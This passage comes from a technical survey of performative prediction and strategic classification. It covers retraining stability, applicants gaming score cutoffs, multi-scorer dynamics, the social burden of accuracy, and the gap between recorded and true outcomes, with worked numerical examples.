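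A cutoff of 50 is stable if nobody games, and 58 is one stable cutoff if everybody does. With the cutoff at 58, everyone with a true score between 48 and 58 moves up to 58. About 53% of them are qualified, so the school is right to accept them. No other cutoff does better, because nobody remains between 48 and 58 and most people below 48 are unqualified.

Now suppose that half the applicants at every score game and the other half never do.

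| Cutoff in use | Share qualified among those who gamed | Next cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 51 |
| 51 | 46% | 52 |
| 52 | 47% | 53 |
| 53 | 48% | 54 |
| 54 | 49% | 50 |

At first, the school can shut out a large group of mostly unqualified gamers by raising the cutoff one point, and it does so again each time they follow. By the time the cutoff reaches 54, the group at the cutoff is split almost evenly between qualified and unqualified applicants. The school is also rejecting honest applicants with scores from 50 to 54, most of whom are qualified. Going back to 50 lets in both groups and reduces mistakes overall, so the cycle starts again and no cutoff is stable.

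Jagadeesan and colleagues proved this for any share of honest applicants strictly between zero and one, provided that the chance of being qualified rises with the score and crosses one half. There isn't even a locally stable cutoff, meaning one that does at least as well as any nearby cutoff on the data it produces. Retraining moves between the cutoff that would be right without gaming and a higher one. In their simulation of 100,000 people, the cutoff swung widely during retraining even when only 1% never gamed. The stable points in the standard model therefore depend on the assumption, false for any real population, that every applicant behaves alike.

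They also doubt that real applicants are so precise. Lenders in the United States commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, but scores in a 2003 dataset don't pile up at 620 or leave a gap below it. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. New York's high-school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but teachers caused them by nudging up scores as they graded, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading. The credit evidence is only suggestive, since lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than the score. The exam case fits the theory better, because the teachers knew the rule and controlled the score.

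Letting gaming be harder for some applicants than others doesn't fix the model, because the difficulty affects who moves but not where they move to. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose instead that each applicant responds to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Some then fall short of the cutoff and others overshoot, so the pile at the cutoff spreads out and the gap below it fills in. For a single feature with a cutoff, they proved that any amount of normally distributed error brings back a locally stable point, and that under mild conditions this point survives when some applicants never game. In their simulations, the error also reduced the oscillation. Imprecise gaming is therefore less destabilizing than precise gaming, even when applicants are equally keen to get in.

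Planning for perfect gamers can set the cutoff too high. A school that expects everyone to game would set it at 60, which is right if they all do. If only half do, a cutoff of 55 makes fewer mistakes. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, planning for perfect gamers gives the highest cutoff across a broad class of plausible behaviours, and so puts the greatest burden on qualified people trying to get in.

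### Several scorers at once

The response also grows stronger when several scorers rely on the same features. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives the example of hedge funds that all forecast the same price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In the model, a feature becomes less predictive as the funds rely on it more, and funds with more capital have more influence. Each fund's feature weights are at least zero and add up to 1. If no feature is redundant, exactly one set of rules is stable, and in this model it also has the lowest total loss, but the funds may still fail to reach it.

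Each fund adjusts its weights by exponentiated gradient descent. It multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the more an increase in that weight would reduce the loss, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A step size η controls how far the factors are from 1. Piliouras and Yu proved that for any given influences, small enough steps lead to the stable point. They also proved that however small the step size is, there are settings in which a large enough total influence produces chaos.

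In the simplest case, two uncorrelated features with variance 1 are equally useful, and all funds start with the same weights and use the same step size η. The stable weights are ½ and ½, and the funds settle there if η × (1 + total influence) is below 2. With η = 0.1, ten funds with an influence of 1 each will settle. With twenty, the product is 2.1, and the weight on the first feature ends up alternating between about 0.69 and 0.31. The weights fail to settle because more funds are reacting to the same data, even though each fund's step size and influence are unchanged.

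Alternation is predictable, but Piliouras and Yu proved that the weights can also follow a pattern called Li-Yorke chaos. In this pattern, there are uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close but always separate again. A tiny error in measuring the present weights can then ruin a long-range forecast. Two features are enough for this chaos, as is a single scorer with enough influence. In simulations, the same patterns appeared when the scorers had only noisy estimates of the slope.

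*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which several scorers who retrain reach a stable equilibrium. Each scorer has its own ρ, and the square root of the sum of their squares must be below 1. Ten scorers with a ρ of 0.3 meet this condition (0.95), but twelve do not (1.04). *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* studies two mortgage lenders that compete on interest rates and credit-score cutoffs, and argues that the usual assumption of a mild response (a small ρ) mostly fails in such markets. If borrowers go to the cheaper lender, a tiny cut in one lender's rate can change both lenders' data at once.

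### Strong feedback around a stable signal

Strong feedback need not prevent retraining from settling if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the rule. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this part the stable signal. His example is watch time on a video platform, which depends partly on a video's quality and partly on the predicted watch time, because that determines how prominently the platform shows the video. For any given features, the average outcome is

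stable signal + κ × old rule

where "old rule" means the prediction that the deployed rule makes for those features. The feedback coefficient κ (kappa) is positive if predictions are self-fulfilling and negative if they are self-defeating.

The scorer retrains by squared error and adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. Consider one set of features with an average outcome of m. Apart from a constant, the scorer minimises

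(a − m)² + δa²

over its new prediction a. The slope is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for m gives

new rule = (stable signal + κ × old rule) / (1 + δ)

The calculation applies separately to each set of features, so how often each set occurs doesn't matter, as long as none disappears. A rule that retraining leaves unchanged must equal the stable signal divided by 1 + δ − κ. Each round of retraining multiplies the difference from that rule by κ/(1 + δ), so retraining converges to it from every starting rule if and only if |κ| is less than 1 + δ. The penalty used for the lender with b = 1.5 was an example, with κ = −1.5 and δ = 1.

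In this example, κ = 3, which means the prediction's influence is three times the prediction's size, and the video has a stable signal of 1.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | grows without limit |
| δ = 6 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.242 | 0.25 |

With δ = 6, each round leaves 3/7 of the remaining distance. A video with twice the stable signal ends up with twice the prediction, so the platform ranks videos by quality even though its own influence is much stronger.

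The level of the predictions is far off, though. When the platform predicts 0.25, the average outcome is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, seven times as much. This may not matter for ranking videos, but a lender that needs actual default rates to set interest rates could not use such predictions as they are. The penalty also has not led retraining to the stable point of the original problem, which is 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5. A platform that deployed −0.5 would see outcomes of −0.5 and have no reason to change, but it would rank the best videos last. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a penalty to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria, but in this example the original equilibrium was the worse one, at least for ranking.

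A scorer can learn κ from two rounds of retraining. The stable signal is the same in both rounds, so subtracting one update from the next cancels it, and each change in the rule is κ/(1 + δ) times the previous change. In the table, the first two changes are 1/7 and 3/49. Their ratio is 3/7, and multiplying by 1 + δ = 7 gives κ = 3. The scorer can then work out the stable signal and move directly to whichever fixed point it wants. This works even when retraining isn't converging. Without the penalty, the changes are 1 and 3, which also give κ = 3.

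The method assumes that nothing else changes between the two rounds. If the stable signal rose from 1 to 1.1 before the second round, the same calculation would give κ = 3.7. Hardt allows κ to differ between sets of features, since the scorer can do the calculation separately for each, but notes that the method fails if κ or the signal varies over time. His formula also assumes that the scorer has enough data to find the exact best fit in each round.

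If only the ranking matters, the scorer can instead rescale the whole rule to a fixed size after each retraining. Hardt proved that for any positive κ, the rule's direction converges to that of the stable signal, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. In his example, clicks are 90% due to a platform's display ranking and 10% due to quality. The tangent of half the angle between the rule and the signal then shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so a rule that starts at a right angle to the signal gets within one degree of it in about 45 rounds. The theorem doesn't cover negative κ, which is the usual case when people game a feature.

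### If gaming destroys the signal

Hardt's argument allows gaming to change how many applicants have five credit lines, but it assumes that repayment among those applicants always equals the stable signal plus κ times the prediction. Gaming can break that assumption. When people open credit lines just to raise their scores, the mix of applicants with five credit lines changes, and a smaller share of them repay.

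If the damage to the signal grows in proportion to the weight, its only effect is to make κ negative. In the credit-line example, the best-fitting weight is 1 − bθ, which corresponds to a stable signal of 1 with κ = −b. A feature can't become less than useless, so the formula must stop at zero. With b = 1.5, the lender's weights then alternate between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1 the signal disappears, and it returns when the lender stops using the feature. The earlier penalty of δ = 1 prevents this because it keeps the weight from going above 0.5, so part of the signal remains.

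A penalty can't stop the weight from cycling if people can fake the feature effortlessly. Suppose that any positive weight, however small, makes everyone fake the feature, and that they stop when the weight is zero. The best-fitting weight is then 1 after a round with zero weight and 0 after a round with positive weight. A penalty of δ = 6 turns the cycle 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 1/7, 0, 1/7, and no finite penalty ends it. Nothing about the feature stays predictive under every rule, so a scorer can only look for other features that are harder to fake.

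Gaming can also permanently destroy the signal, for instance if applicants keep their extra accounts after the lender stops counting them. Retraining under a large enough penalty then settles on a weight of zero, which leaves the lender with a stable rule that ignores the feature. Rescaling does worse if the feedback is self-fulfilling, because each round reproduces the previous ranking exactly. The platform would see a stable ranking that contained only the bias it started with.

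Applicants who game the score perfectly violate the other assumption, that every set of features keeps occurring. When they all move up to a cutoff, nobody remains just below it, so the scorer has no data on what such applicants would do. Hardt therefore shows that strong feedback alone doesn't prevent retraining from settling. Whether a scorer benefits depends on whether its features keep some of their meaning when people try to exploit them.

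### Neural networks and older data

For neural networks, it helps to place the convergence conditions on predictions instead of weights, because very different weights can give the same predictions, and applicants react only to the predictions. Under such conditions, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, proved that retraining converges if

√(Cε) × M / γ is below 1

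Here γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction, and M is the loss's steepest slope. Both equal 1 if predictions and outcomes are single numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is half the squared error. C, which is at least 1, limits how much less weight the shifted population can give to differences between models than the original does. The sensitivity ε now bounds the χ² divergence between two populations, which squares the change in how common each kind of case is and divides the result by how common that kind was before.

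This measure is stricter than the average distance that cases move. If one population contains cases that never occur in the other, the divergence can be infinite, even if those cases moved only slightly. Applicants clustered exactly at a cutoff would have that effect. The result therefore suits populations in which familiar kinds of cases become more or less common. Mofakhami and colleagues give the example of a social network that automatically rejects some posts, after which users change a few details and try again. They model this by drawing new values for the changeable features from the original population. The proof also needs the set of possible prediction functions to be convex, so that the average of any two is also in the set. Without convexity, retraining is guaranteed only to get close to a stable classifier.

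Khorsandi, Gupta and co-authors build on this condition in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. They remove C by measuring sensitivity slightly differently, then show that older data can raise the limit. If the scorer trains on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds, and predictions affect the data in a way that leaves C close to 1, the limit rises from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. Averaging over more rounds has not produced a better limit so far.

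That gain is modest, and they also proved that no way of weighting past data can help much in general. Under the original theorem's conditions, there are problems where at least a fraction ρ/2 of the distance remains after each round, whatever mix the scorer uses. If ρ is 0.8, no mix can guarantee that less than 40% remains. Progress can be much faster in particular cases, as it was when the credit-line lender pooled two rounds.

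An experiment on real credit records with simulated resubmissions tested training on data from several rounds. It measured how much a model's loss changed when the population responded to the model, a change that should approach zero near a stable point. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds. Adding more rounds of data reduced it further, but by less each time, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the number of rounds used.

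### Settling for a mixture of rules

A scorer can avoid both the hardness result and the absence of stable cutoffs by using more than one rule. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the scorer draw a rule at random from a collection each time, and the population responds to the rule drawn. Such a mixture is stable if no single rule would have a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

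No-regret algorithms, a well-studied family, produce stable mixtures. Such an algorithm picks a rule each round, measures the loss, and adjusts. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, and "no regret" means that the average regret per round approaches zero. Ordinary gradient descent has this property if the loss is convex, its slopes are bounded, the permitted rules form a bounded convex set, and the steps shrink at the right rate.

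Farina and Perdomo proved that if a scorer runs such an algorithm and then draws at random from all the rules it has used, the mixture is approximately stable, with an error of at most the regret per round. Low regret is almost the definition of a stable mixture, since both compare the rules in use with the best fixed rule on the same data. Regret is measured on the cases that happened to turn up and stability on the whole population, but this difference averages out because each case is drawn at random from the population that the current rule produced.

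The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so the result holds however strong or abrupt the response is. After T rounds, the error falls in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses and (log T)/T for strongly convex ones. With a more elaborate algorithm, the scorer can also get the faster rate for squared error and logistic loss without any added penalty.

A variant of the earlier example with no stable point shows how this works. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. If the scorer starts from 0 and fits each prediction to all the outcomes so far, instead of only the latest, it gets

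0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, …

The predictions approach ½, while about half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. The average squared error approaches ¼, and no fixed prediction does better on those outcomes. Predicting exactly ½ every time would not be stable, because every outcome would then be 1 and retraining would change the prediction to 1. Plain retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and mixing those two predictions would not work either, because their average loss is 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a scorer that retrains only on the latest round.

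This is consistent with the PPAD result because the goals differ. Anagnostides and colleagues look for a single rule that is the best fit to its own data. A stable mixture only requires that no fixed rule does better on the combined data, so each rule in the mixture may fit its own data badly. There is a similar difference in game theory, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute, but players who use no-regret algorithms easily reach a looser kind of equilibrium in which their choices can be correlated.

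The theorem extends to any number of scorers, however strongly they affect the shared data, if each runs a no-regret algorithm. Their joint history then forms a stable mixture. This is compatible with the chaos that Piliouras and Yu found, because the scorers in their model keep a fixed step size, which does not ensure that regret per round vanishes. Even without chaos, the rules themselves can keep changing when the mixture is stable.

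The weaker notion has practical drawbacks. A lender that draws its rule at random may accept one applicant and reject another with the same record. It also has to keep its old rules available, and applicants may never face a fixed rule they can learn. The basic method builds its mixture over many deployments, but a later paper by Farina and Perdomo shows how to find a stable mixture with few.

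## Does a stable scoring rule still measure what was intended?

When retraining settles, the scorer has a rule that fits the data its use produces. Stability doesn't guarantee that the rule predicts as well as any rule could, that it does little harm to those it scores, or that it still picks out the quality the scorer cares about. A more accurate rule can also do more harm to people or serve the scorer's purpose less well.

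### How far a stable rule can be from the best one

In the loan example from the first section, the lender predicts repayment with probability ½ + θx, and the actual probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where x is 1 for a good record and −1 for a poor one. The average squared error, once borrowers have responded, works out at

¼ − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

| Rule | Weight θ | Predicted repayment, good record | Actual repayment, good record | Average loss |
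|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any scoring | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable rule gives exactly the right probabilities, but the optimal rule has a lower loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers the loss by fitting present data, from steering, which lowers it by making the data easier to predict. A lender that tested the optimal weight of 0.333 on data from the stable rule would measure a loss of 0.194 and keep the stable weight of 0.25. The loss falls to 0.183 only after the lender deploys the optimal weight, partly because borrowers with poor records then get worse terms and repay 23.3% of the time instead of 25%.

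The gap in this example is small, and Perdomo and colleagues proved a general limit on such gaps. Every stable rule lies within a distance of 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where ε is the sensitivity, γ is the curvature of the loss, and L is the most the loss on a case can change when the case moves by one unit. Suppose the two rules are a distance d apart. On the stable rule's data, the curvature makes the optimum's loss at least γd²/2 higher than the stable rule's. Deploying the optimum moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. Its loss after deployment can't exceed the stable rule's, so Lεd is at least γd²/2, and d is at most 2Lε/γ. In the loan example, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the limit is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

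When the response is stronger, the limit can be too wide to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the worst rule available. In a trading version of it, a trader holds a position θ between −1 and 1, the trader's own buying then moves the price by 0.75θ, and the profit is θ times the price move minus a holding cost of θ²/2. A trader who takes the last price move as given will think the best position is equal to that move. Starting from 1, retraining therefore moves the position to 0.75, 0.56 and on towards 0, while the profit falls from 0.25 to 0.14, 0.08 and on towards 0. Because the contraction factor ρ is 0.75, the convergence theorem applies and guarantees that the trader ends up at the least profitable position. The limit 2Lε/γ is 1.5 here, which rules out no position, since none is more than 1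 away from zero.

Retraining can also go wrong in more ordinary problems. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, studied a scorer that predicts a single number under squared error, when its prediction changes the outcome's average, its spread, or both. If only the average changes, the stable rule is also the optimum. If the spread changes too, the stable rule's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by a fraction

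s² / (1 − m)²

m and s are how much the average and the standard deviation rise per unit of prediction. Suppose both the average and the standard deviation are 1 + 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction. Predicting 0 gives a loss of 1 (counting half the squared error). Retraining moves the prediction to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on toward 2, where the average outcome is also 2 but the loss has doubled. Again ρ is below 1, and the scorer's starting rule was the best one. Retraining doesn't account for the spread because, on data already collected, the best prediction is the average however widely the outcomes vary.

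A penalty on large predictions can correct this, but the right penalty depends on m, s and two other constants, and a scorer that knew all four could calculate the optimum directly. Kabra and Patel also found that retraining on a fixed number of cases per round never settles, because each round's sampling error affects the next round's data. With 100 cases per round and a standard deviation of 1, the prediction keeps varying around the stable point by about 0.12 when m = 0.5 and about 0.23 when m = 0.9.

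### Anticipating the response

To find a better rule than the stable one, the scorer has to learn how the data would change under other rules, which it can do by deploying slightly different rules and comparing the losses. At the stable weight of 0.25, the lender can't reduce its loss on current data by changing the weight. But if it deploys 0.2 and then 0.3, it will measure losses of about 0.194 and 0.184, which suggests raising the weight. The difference is small compared with the variation between individual loans, so the lender would need nearly 4,000 loans under each weight before the difference reached twice its standard error.

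Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed that such trials lead to the optimum when the loss after the response is convex, because then any local minimum is also a global one. They proved that this loss is convex if ρ is at most ½ and every rule does at least as well on the data produced by a blend of two rules as on the same blend of the data each rule produces separately. If the data shift linearly with the rule, the loss can be convex even when the response is very strong. This method doesn't require a theory of how people behave, but it uses a lot of data, and every trial changes how the lender treats real applicants.

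The lender could instead estimate the response and then calculate the best rule. As with κ in the previous section, this takes two deployments. People with good records repay 70% of the time at a weight of 0 and 75% at a weight of 0.25, so the effect of the score must be 0.2. The lender can then set the weight directly to 0.333.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic developed a two-stage method for rules with many weights. The scorer first deploys randomly chosen rules and uses least squares to estimate how far each weight shifts the data. The scorer then deploys a rule with all weights at zero, to see the data without any response, and combines the two results to simulate the data under any other rule. To get within Δ of the lowest loss with d weights, this method needs a number of cases proportional to d/Δ, while trial perturbations need d²/Δ². For ten weights and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 cases versus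 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

The paper compares the methods on the credit simulator from the earlier sections. The two-stage method needed a few thousand cases, while trial perturbations had not fully converged after a million. With strong gaming (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, ordinary gradient retraining stopped improving early, and trial perturbations failed. However, applicants in the simulator change their features by exactly the straight-line formula that the two-stage method assumes. The paper also treats the two-stage method's lead over retraining at ε = 0.0001 as evidence that stable rules are much worse than optimal ones. That seems doubtful, because the two rules should be almost identical with so little gaming. Slow convergence is a likelier reason for the gap.

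Real people won't follow an assumed formula exactly, and Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, worked out what happens when the formula is wrong. The scorer picks a family of possible responses, such as best responses with an unknown cost of gaming. It deploys varied rules, finds the member of the family that best fits the resulting data, and calculates the optimum as if that member were the truth. They proved that the resulting loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

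2 × (misspecification error + sampling error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all permitted rules, between the loss the fitted family predicts with unlimited data and the actual loss. More data can't reduce it. The sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. Search methods that assume no particular form of response avoid the misspecification error but need far more data. With ten weights, one such method needs about 2,000 times as many cases to halve its error bound.

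Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with another coin. The prediction θ, between 0 and 1, raises the chance of heads to ½ + μθ + ηθ², but the scorer assumes a straight line, ½ + βθ. If μ and η are both 0.1, the scorer ends up choosing 0.635, close to the true optimum of 0.634, so the wrong formula does almost no harm. If η is 0.2 instead, the scorer ends up choosing 0.75 when the best prediction is 1, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error.

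The same thing happened in a simulation where applicants' costs of gaming rose more steeply than the scorer assumed. The method quickly settled on a rule that was not the best. The guarantee can also be very loose. If the loss is at most 1 and 5% of people behave in ways the model doesn't cover, the guarantee allows an excess loss of up to 0.2, more than the whole loss in the loan example. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds how far the chosen rule itself can be from the true optimum, provided the loss is bounded and has enough curvature after people respond.

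These methods suit a scorer that already knows roughly how people respond. A scorer that misjudges those responses may do worse by anticipating them than by retraining. For example, a school might assume that everyone games perfectly and set its cutoff too high. A later section describes a field test in Kenya of a rule designed to anticipate responses.

### What accuracy costs the people being scored

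The loss measures the scorer's errors but not the cost to people of getting a fair decision. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the social burden and defines it as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to incur it.

Take the school from the previous section, and suppose that every applicant is willing to add up to 10 points by gaming.

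| Cutoff | Correct decisions | Average points a qualified applicant must add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 4.2 |
| 55 | 74.75% | 5.5 |
| 60 | 75% | 7.2 |

Raising the cutoff from 50, the best choice without gaming, to 60 improves accuracy by one percentage point and increases the burden by more than 70%. Raising it only to 55 gives three quarters of the improvement with less than half of the extra burden. Every cutoff from 55 to 60 is stable, so a school that waits for retraining to settle could end up anywhere in that range. The school could not tell from its error rate how much effort it was demanding.

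Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general when costs are "outcome monotonic", meaning that it costs more to reach features associated with a higher chance of being qualified, and nothing to move to features associated with a lower one. Under this condition, any rule that is more accurate than the best gaming-blind cutoff also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule therefore imposes the highest burden of all the rules worth considering, since raising the cutoff further would reduce accuracy and increase the burden. They recommend choosing a cutoff between the gaming-blind one and the most accurate one, and in some cases dropping a feature. A university might stop asking for a standardised test, for example, if the test costs applicants hundreds of dollars and adds little to the accuracy of admissions.

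The burden can also fall unevenly. If raising a score by one point is twice as hard for one group as for another, that group's burden is twice as high at every cutoff, and the gap between the groups widens as the cutoff rises. A similar gap appears if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They calculated that the gap in burden grows with the lender's cutoff. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so the study doesn't establish how large the gap in burden is.

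### Gaming and improvement

The social burden counts all effort as a loss. That is right for gaming, but a pupil who studies to pass a test also learns something. A scorer that cares about the quality it is trying to measure may want people to respond to its rule, as long as they respond by improving that quality.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a scoring rule can encourage the desired effort. Suppose that an hour of studying adds 1 point to a student's exam mark and 1 to the homework mark, while an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark and nothing to the exam. If both marks count equally, copying earns 3 points per hour and studying earns 2. If the exam counts more than twice as much as homework, studying earns more, even though homework still counts. But if students could also gain 2 points per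 hour by cheating in the exam, no choice of weights would make studying earn the most, because 30 minutes of cheating in the exam and 20 minutes of copying would produce the same marks as an hour of studying. In general, a rule can encourage the desired effort unless another way of spending time produces equally good results on every measure with less effort.

The teacher in this example knows that studying makes students better and copying doesn't, but scorers often don't know which behaviours cause improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule will improve. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants will spend time on projects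 without becoming better at the job. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases.

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" measures improvement as the average change in the true outcome when people respond to a rule, and says the rule encourages gaming if this change is zero or negative. The paper proves that anyone who could always design a rule that encourages improvement could also work out which variables cause which. Suppose two variables, such as open-source work and skill, are directly linked. Treat skill as the outcome, and assume people can change their open-source work without effort but can't feasibly change anything else. A rule that improves skill then exists only if open-source work causes skill, so whether such a rule can be found shows the direction of the link. Repeating this for every link recovers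 the whole causal structure, given a list of which variables are linked.

Data collected by passive observation generally can't settle the direction of every link, so the scorer needs experiments or outside knowledge. Miller, Milli and Hardt's theorem means that a scorer can't avoid the causal question with a cleverer fitting method, though they stress that the task isn't impossible. Ordinary retraining doesn't address the question, because it finds features that predict the outcome, and an effect of skill can predict skill as well as a cause can. Miller, Milli and Hardt also proved that the same causal problem arises in constructing an outcome-monotonic cost from data, which applying Milli and colleagues' theorem would require.

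A scorer can't solve the problem by removing every feature that doesn't cause the quality being measured. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark, rewarding the mark still leads to more knowledge. The outcome depends on which response is easiest, and so on how much effort each action takes as well as on what it causes. It also depends on what people believe. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies applicants who don't fully know the rule or how their features affect one another. They may put effort into the wrong features even when the rule rewards the right ones.

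When gaming takes less effort than improvement, a single test usually can't make improvement the better choice. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that a series of tests sometimes can. In its model, people move up or down a ladder of levels, with harder tests and larger rewards higher up. Each test measures only the sum of a person's real ability and any gaming. Ability carries over to the next test, apart from a share that fades, but the effect of gaming does not.

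As an invented example, suppose a person needs 10 points on every test. Each point takes 1 unit of effort to fake and 3 to gain by learning, and a fifth of real ability fades between tests. Faking takes 10 units every time, while learning takes 30 for the first test and 6 for each later one to replace what has faded. From the seventh test on, learning has taken less effort in total. If half of ability faded between tests, learning would take 15 units for each later test, and faking would always take less effort.

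Huang and colleagues proved that improvement can bring greater benefits than gaming in the long run if the thresholds rise in small steps, so that the next level is always within reach of someone who has kept up. If the thresholds are badly designed, gaming brings greater benefits, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels. The analysis compares people who never game with people who never improve, each choosing whatever benefits them most at the moment. In simulations, people who never gamed also did better than people who mixed gaming and improvement at random.

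A scoring rule can have a low loss without improving outcomes, even when nobody games it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic describe a self-fulfilling case in which every rule is stable because the average outcome always equals the prediction. Outcomes vary more when the prediction is higher, so the rule with the lowest loss predicts zero for everyone, and everyone then gets zero. If the outcomes were exam results, the school would correctly predict that every pupil fails.

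### When the outcome can be gamed too

All the theorems so far assume that the recorded outcome is the true one. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends the standard model by letting outcomes change when people change the features that cause them, but it still assumes that an improvement in the outcome is real. Performative prediction also measures the loss against whatever outcome the scorer records.

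Recorded outcomes are often stand-ins too. In the credit data that Milli and colleagues used, a borrower counts as defaulting if they fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years. Someone who takes out a new loan to pay off an old one counts as repaying, even if they default on the new loan after the two years.

Suppose that in the loan example a good score only makes refinancing easier and doesn't help anyone repay in the end. More debts then look paid on time, while some people with poor scores can't refinance, miss the deadline and pay in full later. The recorded chance of repayment is still ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, but the true chance is ½ + 0.2x under every rule.

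| Weight θ | Loss against recorded repayment | Loss against true repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.210 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| 0.333 (optimal on the records) | 0.183 | 0.228 |

The lender starts at 0.2, which happens to be the right weight. Retraining moves it to 0.25, where its predictions match its records perfectly and it has no reason to change the weight. If it anticipates borrowers' response, it moves on to 0.333 and does worse still, although each step looks like progress in its own figures. Miller, Milli and Hardt's measure of improvement has the same weakness if the lender applies it to the records, because a rise in refinancing among borrowers with good scores would look like a rise in their ability to repay.

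More data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake, because the records are identical whether good scores help people repay or only help them refinance. The lender would have to measure repayment another way, for instance by following a sample of borrowers until they had paid off all their debts or defaulted. Even then, it could trust the sample only as long as borrowers had no way, or no reason, to game that measure too.

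## Does it help if the scored parties adapt slowly?

In the basic model, the scored parties finish responding to each rule before the scorer refits it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this wait can vary widely. Traffic settles within hours of a navigation app sending drivers down new roads, but loan applicants may need years to learn how a new scoring rule works. If a lender can only learn from real applicants, finding a good rule could take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. Even if the lender could predict how applicants will eventually behave, a rule suited to that behaviour would be wrong until they had adapted. A lender that refits early trains on a mixture of old and new behaviour.

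### Data with a memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the rule. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr:

new data = Tr(old data; rule)

In each round the scorer publishes a rule, the population moves from its previous state to a new one, and the scorer observes the result. In one of their examples, called geometric decay, a fixed share λ of the population catches up with the current rule each round and the rest stay as they were:

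Tr(d; θ) = (1 − λ)d + λD(θ)

Here d is the old data, and D(θ) is the data that θ would produce if everybody responded. The basic model is the case λ = 1. With λ = 0.25 and an unchanged rule, 25% of the adjustment is complete after one round, 44% after two and about 90% after eight. (Kehrenberg and colleagues use λ for the share that stays put, which is the reverse.)

Brown and colleagues define stability for a rule and a data distribution together. The pair is stable if the data no longer change while the rule stays in use, and the rule is the best fit to those data. The first condition is new, and it is needed because a rule can fit today's data perfectly while people are still adjusting to it, in which case it won't fit next year's.

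Some populations never come to rest, even under a fixed rule. They might switch back and forth between two states, for example. Brown and colleagues rule this out with a condition called joint sensitivity. Take two populations and deploy a different rule on each. After one round, the distance between the populations must be at most

a × (previous distance between the populations + distance between the rules)

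If a is below 1, a population that faces the same rule for long enough ends up in the same state wherever it started.

### Why the convergence condition looks stricter

Brown and colleagues proved that ordinary retraining, with one refit per round, converges to a unique stable pair if a(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β is again the smoothness of the loss and γ its curvature. Without memory, a sensitivity below γ/β was enough. They describe their condition as stricter and show with an example that it has to be.

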